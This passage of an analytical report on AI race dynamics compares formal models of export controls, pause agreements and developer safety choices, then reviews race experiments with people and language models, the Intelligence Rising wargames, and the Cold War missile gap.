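Export controls change what rivals can build as well as what they believe, while talk about the stakes changes only their beliefs. Governments aim the controls at hardware because it is the easiest input to withhold. As Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, AI chips are physical goods that depend on a handful of suppliers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Hardware also matters a great deal to performance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks.

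Export controls can widen the lead, reduce the number of racers, hide progress and increase enmity. They also make computing more expensive for the laggard. The models disagree about some of these effects because they differ in a few assumptions.

### The lead against enmity

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Export controls that lengthen the lead increase Δ, and any resentment they cause increases e. Controls therefore make the leader more careful only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

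Suppose enmity starts at 0.6 and controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4. The table gives the leader's safety and the resulting risk for different effects of controls on enmity. The last column also accounts for luck, by solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues with decisiveness (m) set to 5. All values are illustrative.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Disaster risk with luck |
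|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| Enmity unchanged | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% | 18% |
| Break-even enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% | 39% |
| Strong resentment | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% | 46% |

The lead grows by a third, so enmity can also grow by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, before it cancels the leader's extra safety. When luck also affects who wins, the break-even enmity falls to about 0.65, because the laggard wins about a third of the races and its own carelessness adds to the risk.

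In the model without luck, the leader's safety depends on the laggard's enmity, which weakens the case for export controls because they anger the laggard. If controls halved the value that Beijing puts on a safe American victory, from 40 to 20 on the scale used earlier, its enmity would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, cancelling the benefit of the longer lead. In the model with luck, the risk reaches 42 percent if only the laggard's enmity rises to 0.9, and 46 percent if both sides' enmity does.

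A longer lead also stops helping once it exceeds enmity, because the leader is already taking every precaution.

### Why a capable laggard changes the answer

Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, found that keeping a capable, hostile laggard behind can raise the risk, because the laggard gambles on an immature system. Luck alone can't explain why this result differs from the model above. In the table, a longer lead lowers the risk even when luck plays a part, as long as enmity stays the same.

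The models differ mainly in how being behind affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability and safety as separate, so a laggard can be as careful as the leader if it accepts a lower chance of winning. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the same knowledge makes a system more powerful and shows how to use it safely. A laggard therefore has only a dangerous version to deploy, and an export control that slows its learning also delays when it can deploy safely. Deploying the dangerous version can end the race in disaster however far ahead the leader is, whereas the laggard in the first model never wins and so does no harm.

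In the earlier example, the laggard's attempt had a 14 percent chance of ending the race, which was enough to make it gamble at an enmity of 0.9. By the same rough rule, controls strict enough to cut that chance to 10 percent would lead it to wait. The worst controls in this model anger the laggard without weakening it much.

### Dearer computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the price of computing directly. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The two outputs are

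performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

odds of causing no disaster = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race.

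If a higher price leads identical developers to cut both kinds of computing to a fraction c of the old amount, their odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). This factor is greater than 1 only if θ > α/β, that is, if performance would otherwise outpace safety. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. If developers then cut their computing to a quarter, the odds of safety double when θ is 2, say from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1. When θ is 0.5, they fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when developers can change how they divide their computing.

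That result concerns a price rise for everybody, such as a tax, but an export control raises the price for only one side. Doubling the laggard's price is equivalent to doubling everyone's and then halving the leader's with a subsidy, so the effect of an export control also depends on the effect of that subsidy.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can use its cheap computing for safety. A modest subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, because it speeds up the developer without ending the contest, and its competitors neglect safety to stay in the race. Export controls can remove competition, but they don't give the leader the cheap computing that makes a large subsidy so effective. The large-subsidy result also depends on a fixed prize. If better performance is valuable in itself, as it is for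 companies selling AI services, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals drop out.

Which developer to support depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is high, subsidizing the more productive developer usually works better than subsidizing its competitor, because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidize neither. When θ is low, both developers are willing to spend on safety. In that case, if either can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one so that it doesn't fall behind and cut corners on safety.

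Subsidising the more cautious developer doesn't always make a race safer. Jensen and colleagues model a race in which one developer believes safety is expensive and its competitor believes it is cheap. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the beliefs are far enough apart, it is better to subsidise the cautious developer. If that developer is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often lowers safety because its competitor responds by taking more risks. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one, which gives up more safety under competitive pressure and so regains more when the pressure eases. Even if American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, a chip advantage for them would not necessarily make the race safer.

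These findings come from solving the game by computer at many chosen parameter values, and the paper describes them as robust observations, not theorems. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race. The paper cites little evidence on how safety improves with computing, and θ is an assumption.

### Fewer racers and less information

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips with the materials for weapons of mass destruction and argues that controls would limit what rogue actors can build. In the models, extra racers usually raise the risk, so shutting out small groups should lower it. Controls are less likely to make a large state drop out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that earn ordinary benefits from each AI advance while they compete for a final breakthrough. A laggard that falls far enough behind gives up if the ordinary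 benefits are small, but if they are large, it keeps doing research however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it something to stop. The second case seems to fit China, since AI has commercial and military uses.

A laggard that turns to smuggled or domestic chips also becomes harder to observe. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, warns that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. In the first model, a leader that can't see its rival's capability can't take more care when its lead grows. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress can also make pacing harder to sustain.

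### Trading access for restraint

A government that controls technology exports can offer access in exchange for commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries would keep their access to the most advanced chips by joining a non-proliferation regime. This would give importers a reason to join even if they disliked the rules. The paper predicts complaints that the agreement divides the world unfairly, perhaps from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

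Stafford and Trager work out when such a trade is self-enforcing. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause a failure that harms both sides. Any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. The leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a transfer or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, and both face fewer failures.

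Whether both sides accept a sharing deal depends on the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both accept. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard, who races anyway. Export controls that widened the gap from one discovery to two could therefore make a deal possible, but widening it from two to three would remove the leader's reason to make one.

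The pact also depends on high stakes. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader won't share, whatever the size of the gap. Talk of a decisive prize, which is harmful in the one-shot models, could make a worried leader more willing to bargain in this one.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail in cases where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader offers only money, the gap keeps growing until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would race while it still has a chance, so the leader never makes the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it preserves the laggard's ability to return to the race.

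The main difficulty is that a laggard could cheat by researching in secret while receiving technology. For some parameter values, this possibility prevents a deal. For others, the pact holds even if the leader can't monitor the laggard at all, because research is costly and a failure would expose the cheating. The model also leaves out a problem with chips. The knowledge shared in the model is old and keeps the laggard a fixed distance behind the leader, but the laggard could use new chips to train the system it promised not to build.

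Stafford and Trager see the same bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but states without such weapons refused to sign until the text promised help with civilian nuclear power. The evidence on the bargain's results is mixed. Some studies they cite find that states receiving civilian assistance were more likely to seek weapons, but one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

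### How long a pause can hold

The other possible trade is restraint for restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines how long two countries could keep a verified pause. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because most of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less of it remains to be gained as the gap closes.

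Both countries then freeze their capabilities, but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore has more computing power to use. It would overtake the frozen leader in 12 months if it started cheating immediately, in 8.6 months if it started after one year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, even though the gap between the two frozen systems stays the same.

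Gan assigns illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for a kept agreement, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for cheating without a response. A cheat who is caught in time gets the race payoff, so cheating brings no gain if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. As the response time shrinks, inspectors must find evidence faster to keep the chance that high, which raises the cost of inspections. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and won't spend more than that on inspections. With the assumed costs, the cost reaches that limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

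| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from the leader's knowledge | Never |

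The AI Futures Project's proposed pause would last five years, far longer than any of these. Even within the limit, inspections at the minimum level deter cheating only by making it not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

The calculation treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in Gan's scenario, the leader still reaches the final milestone first even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out a 36-month pause. The dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

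A warning of disaster can weaken this kind of agreement. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's own, in which a race brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than restart the race after catching the other side cheating. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and inspections don't deter cheating. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a renewed race safe enough, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

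Export controls could support a pause by slowing the follower's catch-up. In Gan's scenario, the initial catch-up time rises from 12 to 13.3 months if the growth of the follower's research capacity is halved, and to 13.5 months if the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter. Halving the spread of knowledge from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. Chip controls do less than limits on the spread of knowledge because the follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's knowledge, a share that Gan infers from the assumed lag and catch-up time. If catch-up time is used as a rough stand-in for the lead, an increase from 12 to 13.5 months would allow enmity to rise only from 0.6 to 0.675 before the leader's safety fell.

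Much depends on how the leader uses the extra time. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower keeps racing, the global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. Capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk to 97 percent, because the cap slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up and has a very powerful system. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's programme also runs to completion, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, or to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

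Gan's equations also imply that the response time would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, though the paper doesn't test this case. A cap on new chips for both countries might therefore do more to support a pause than a ban on sales to one of them.

### Predicted signs

The table gives the predicted direction of each effect on disaster risk and what someone would have to measure to know whether the prediction applies.

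| Channel | Model | Predicted effect on risk | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider lead | Armstrong and colleagues | Lower if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity | The lead and the laggard's enmity, before and after controls |
| Wider lead | Stafford and colleagues | Higher if the laggard is capable and hostile; often lower otherwise | How likely the laggard's immature system is to work, and how dangerous it is |
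| Dearer computing for all | Jensen and colleagues | Lower if θ > α/β; otherwise higher | How safety and performance improve with computing |
| Dearer computing for the laggard only | Jensen and colleagues | Either; small price gaps can raise it | The same, plus the size of the price gap |
| Fewer racers | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Lower | How many developers actually stop |
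| Laggard gives up | Stafford and Trager | Lower, but only if ordinary AI benefits are small | What the laggard earns from AI without winning |
| Less information | Fudenberg and Koh | Higher when the danger is in the middle range | How long a rival's progress stays hidden |
| More enmity | Armstrong and colleagues | Higher or unchanged | How the laggard values the leader's safe victory |
| Knowledge-sharing pact | Stafford and Trager | Either, as a wider gap can allow a pact or prevent one | The gap, and each side's gain from racing |
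| Slower catch-up in a pause | Gan | Lower | Time the laggard would need to overtake a paused leader |

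## Race experiments and wargames

Most of the models so far predict what rivals will do if they understand their payoffs and act on them. Researchers have tested such predictions by putting volunteers, and more recently language models, into small race games. Others have run wargames about a race between governments and companies, adding theft, secrecy and war.

### A race that runs on imitation

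The race games come from the model in *To regulate or not*. In it, a race lasts W rounds, and in each round a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s > 1. In each round the developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a prize B. A developer that always chooses unsafe development loses everything with probability p, and one that chooses it half the time loses everything with probability p/2. A regulator may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round.

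The players belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating best responses, so the model predicts which behaviour will spread. Some always choose safe, some always choose unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the prize is large and near, round earnings hardly matter. Two safe developers each average B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast, so each averages s times as much but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore earn more by being safe when

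s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation may still favour the unsafe. Suppose the population is evenly split. A safe developer averages B/2W against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, which beats it to the prize. An unsafe developer averages (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe development then earns more, and so spreads, only if

3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

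The table applies these cutoffs when unsafe development is one and a half times as fast.

| Chance that constant corner-cutting ends in a setback | Behaviour that spreads | What earns developers more as a group | Effect of forcing them to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers their earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises their earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

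Catching careless developers achieves little in this kind of race, because a developer that loses its earnings for one round, or for that round and every later one, can still win the much larger prize. The researchers conclude that regulators would have to control speed itself.

When the prize is very far off, earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and regulation can do harm over a different range of setback risks. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. Without monitoring, the unsafe pair does better when the chance of a setback is below 50 percent. But players who start safe and copy their opponents can make safe development the norm even when the chance is lower than that. In that range, less monitoring would raise average earnings.

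*To regulate or not* calls these average earnings social welfare, but they include only the developers. The results for a near prize hold when developers share the damage from a setback, but the earnings still leave out harm to the public from an unsafe system. The finding that regulation can cost more than it gains therefore applies only to developers' earnings.

When more than two developers are racing and the prize is near, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. By contrast, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe development is much less common when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few, and that regulators might then influence the whole population by targeting a minority. The benefit almost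 disappears when every developer has the same number of rivals. Frontier AI looks more like this second case, because it has a handful of developers who nearly all compete with one another.

### Paying people to race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a version of this game with human players. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player took the role of a company and raced against one other player. In each round, a safe choice moved the company one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

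The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. Losers faced no setback. Participants were paid £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, and the race prize was worth £2.

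Players could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and progress throughout. In the terms used earlier, information was public and the players were equal in capability.

The next table compares the results with the predictions of the evolutionary model in its standard form. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) recomputed these predictions for *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study of language models in the same game.

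| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after round one | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected that a player's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

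The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the model predicted. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in this treatment than in the other two, but the comparison is weak because the three ran at different times and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference between treatments is no longer significant in the regressions, which account for nationality. The evolutionary model resembles the results only when its players respond weakly to earnings and often switch strategy at random.

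The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe earn 59 units each. If one player chooses unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the first wins by half a step and takes the whole prize. That player's chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, so their expected payoff is about 109, 103 and 99 units in the three treatments. The incentive to choose unsafe once is therefore almost the same in all of them. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same feature, since a tiny cut in safety can decide a race between equals.

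### Does falling behind make people careless?

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their registered hypotheses had failed. It is also narrower than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes the player's first choice in the race, and slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't.

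If both players had just chosen unsafe, the effect reverses in the same estimates, and each step ahead raises a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a fifth. Across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely on average to choose unsafe. That average may hide a real effect of falling behind, because players who often choose unsafe get ahead by doing so.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from a wish to catch up. Only winners face a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose unsafe without risk and earn at least 1.4 units more per round. In Stafford and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a capable laggard gambles even though a failure would harm both sides.

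The evidence that players respond to each other is stronger. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This finding is also exploratory, and it weakens in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which accounts for some pairs being less careful than others throughout. In that regression, the estimate is about a third as large and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were careless anyway.

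The researchers suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Having some participants play alone, or for a smaller prize, would have tested that directly.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported results for seven language models in the two-player game, with the same steps, payoffs, risks and rule for ending the race. Each model played against a copy of itself, which produced 60 sequences of choices per model. The researchers compared these with the choices of 340 people from the human experiment.

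| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people differed in how they played. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, though 13 percent of the sequences fit none of them, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

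The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano was about equally cautious at every level. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent unsafe choices at the lowest level to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is the pattern that gives two identical players the highest payoff. Over a race of expected length, two players who always choose unsafe expect about 61 units each at 10 percent and about 7 at 90 percent, compared with 59 for two who always choose safe.

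A short addition to the prompt could outweigh all of this. Describing the company's executive as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk appetite measured before the race was almost unrelated to later choices. These results aren't directly comparable, because the models were given an instruction, whereas risk appetite is a trait. A fair comparison would give human players the same instruction.

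It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers ran a comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. When the story changed but the rules stayed the same, its unsafe choices shifted by up to 34 points. The study includes no such test of the seven models, five of which are small or low-cost versions. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

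These results are useful mainly as a warning about using language models to stand in for governments in simulated races. The choice of model, or one sentence in its briefing, could determine whether the simulated state is cautious or reckless. The results are not evidence about how states behave, because a language model in this game has no voters, armed forces or memory of past crises, and it faces a copy of itself.

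The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote the evolutionary model, the human experiment and the language-model study, so the three are not independent. No other group has yet repeated the human experiment.

### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive published record of AI wargames. It describes 43 sessions of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours.

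Four teams play, two as governments (the United States and China) and two as technology companies such as Alphabet or Baidu. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research capacity. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. Research moves through levels towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

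Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least 10 of the 43 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Other groups included university classes, think tanks, four AI companies and two insurers. Five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk.

The facilitators use words such as "often" and "most games" instead of giving counts. The table compares some of their reports with features of the game that may have encouraged the reported results.

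| What happened | How often | Feature that may have encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced each other | Almost always, if all research was public | Each team has its own conditions for victory |
| Teams stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games | Teams have a cyber score and can act in secret |
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate | Most games | The designers made this the default unless governments act early |
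| Several teams reached transformative AI on the last turn | Often | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that every team can use |
| The losing side used force to stop the winner | Often, after a race | Teams have a military score to spend |

In every model discussed earlier, a laggard can cut corners or give up, but it can't attack its rival, for example by bombing a data centre. In the wargames, the teams tended to form two national blocs, and the losing bloc often attacked before its rival could deploy its AI system. The facilitators say that running the games has made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. A longer lead makes the leader more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but if real governments behaved as the teams did, it could also make an attack more likely.

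Chips also came up often in the games. Disruption to their supply, usually after a crisis over Taiwan, slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations between the teams less stable. This fits the worry that controls delay AI progress while increasing hostility. But the facilitators were describing wars and blockades as well as trade restrictions, and they didn't compare games with and without controls.

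Players usually had companies stress safety when talking to governments while giving it a low priority in their own research. Many teams publicly condemned others for things they were secretly doing themselves, and some broke agreements in the last minutes of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which usually happened only when a government imposed it by nationalising companies or partnering with them.

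The players portrayed China as more consistent than the United States in trying to reduce risk, because American policy often changed after an election. They also found it easier to nationalise companies in China. China was more likely to attack when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety. The facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

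These impressions are better evidence about the players than about Beijing. Apart from eight online sessions, every game took place in Europe, the United States or Singapore, and 21 were in Britain. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, so the players are unlikely to have portrayed the Chinese leadership reliably.

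The way the evidence was gathered adds to the doubt. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions, and wrote up the lessons with a fourth author, who led the discussion of what they had learned. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this process could bias the findings and that the designers may have pushed the story in particular directions.

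### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

Anyone can check the race experiment's rules and count its players' choices, but the players risked only their own earnings, for a prize of £2. The game leaves out the central danger in most of the models, a disaster that ruins everyone. The wargames include that danger, and experts often played them. But no two games were alike, so nobody can say whether a race led to war because of the race itself, the facilitator or the players.

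The experiment and the wargames both give some support to the idea that rivals react to each other's carelessness. In the experiment, unsafe choices tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choices. In the wargames, companies raced almost every time they could see each other's research. These results agree with the trust game, in which a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do so. They also suggest that advocates should be careful about publicising a rival's shortcuts unless they can offer a way to stop them.

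Neither kind of evidence tests the two policies that matter most here. No study compared players who were told that the winner would dominate the century with players who were told nothing, and none took computing power away from one side to see how the other would respond. Both tests are possible. An experiment could give a speech about national power to a random half of its pairs and make a setback wipe out both players' earnings. A wargame could vary its opening briefing in the same way. Forty-three games split into two groups would reveal only large differences, but they would provide the first direct measurement of a race effect under controlled conditions.

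## Past technology races as a test

Earlier technology races might show how governments behave when they fear for their survival, which experiments with volunteers playing for £2 can't. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four such races. They sort them by whether the rivals could see each other's capability and by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader, and judge whether each laggard took a high or a low risk.

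In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, a laggard with capability y sets its safety at y/(1 + e) if capabilities are private and at (1 − e) × Δ/e if they are public, with Δ/e capped at 1. Laggards therefore take the least care under secrecy when their capability is low, and under openness when they are close behind the leader. The table shows where the four cases fall and gives the laggard's safety level from these formulas, with enmity at 0.5 and the leader's capability at 1.

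| | Laggard close behind (y = 0.9) | Laggard far behind (y = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | Low risk: South Africa's bomb (safety 0.60) | High risk: the missile race (0.27) |
| Capabilities visible | High risk: the space race (0.10) | Low risk: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (0.50) |

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders expected that if the United States thought it was far behind, it would give up the race and accept their demands. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that mass production had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the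 agency's analysts had accepted this as fact by June.

The table gives successive American forecasts of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The actual number was 91.

| Date of forecast | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |

The forecasts for mid-1961 were even less accurate. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 launchers by then, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Soviet Union had 4, and the United States had about 40 missiles.

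The Air Force did not base its figure on observed launch sites. In August 1960, American intelligence could not positively identify a single operational site, according to the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. The agencies expected a large force partly because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, but they didn't know that it had decided to deploy very few of these missiles, which were cumbersome and hard to fuel. The head of Air Force intelligence also believed that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to force their will on the United States or destroy it. Anyone who held that view could explain the missing sites as a failure to find them. Parkinson and Potter add that the services' dissenting footnotes served their own short-term interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest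 figures.

Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, largely ended the dispute. In September 1961, the agencies' estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, with a figure of about 50.

Most of the American build-up came after this point, which suggests that a false belief about the Soviet Union was not the only thing driving it. *Historical Statistics of the United States* lists 60 American ICBM warheads in 1961, when each missile carried one, 627 in 1963 and 897 in 1965. The total passed 1,000 in 1966, a year later than Emery-Xu and colleagues report. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists only about 220 Soviet ICBMs of the two main types in 1965. The United States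 then led by about four to one, and Khrushchev's bluff had helped to create that lead.

Some of the missiles deployed after 1961 came from programmes that were already under way. But in *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball dates the Kennedy administration's strategic missile decisions to 1961–1964, so officials were still making choices after the missile gap had disappeared. In September 1961 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended buying another 100 Minuteman missiles for fixed sites and 50 mobile ones (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). The Air Force wanted 600 for fixed sites. General Thomas Power, commander of the bomber and missile force, wanted 10,000 in all, and McNamara eventually settled on 1,000. Better intelligence may have helped him resist the larger requests, but the total was still far above the few dozen missiles that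 President Eisenhower had once thought sufficient.

Politicians were also slow to give up the claim. John Kennedy was one of the senators who had backed the Air Force's warnings. When McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, Kennedy, by then president, said it would be "premature" to judge. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls this a lie. But the CIA still expected 50 to 100 Soviet launchers that summer, so the evidence was less settled than Reeves implies.

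The missile gap is a good example of alarm that lasted longer than its cause, but it fits the model badly. In the model's private-information race, nobody bluffs or is mistaken about a particular rival, whereas the United States wrongly believed it was about to fall far behind. If capabilities had been public and that belief had been true, the model would have predicted that the United States would act cautiously, which is roughly what Khrushchev hoped for. The episode therefore supports the warning against exaggerating a rival's progress more directly than it supports the equations.

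This evidence also concerns the number of missiles, while the model concerns precautions. Stafford and colleagues give a better example of a government trading safety for performance. Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his order if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an accidental war more likely. But he was preparing for an invasion, so his decision is weak evidence about the effect of a race to build missiles.

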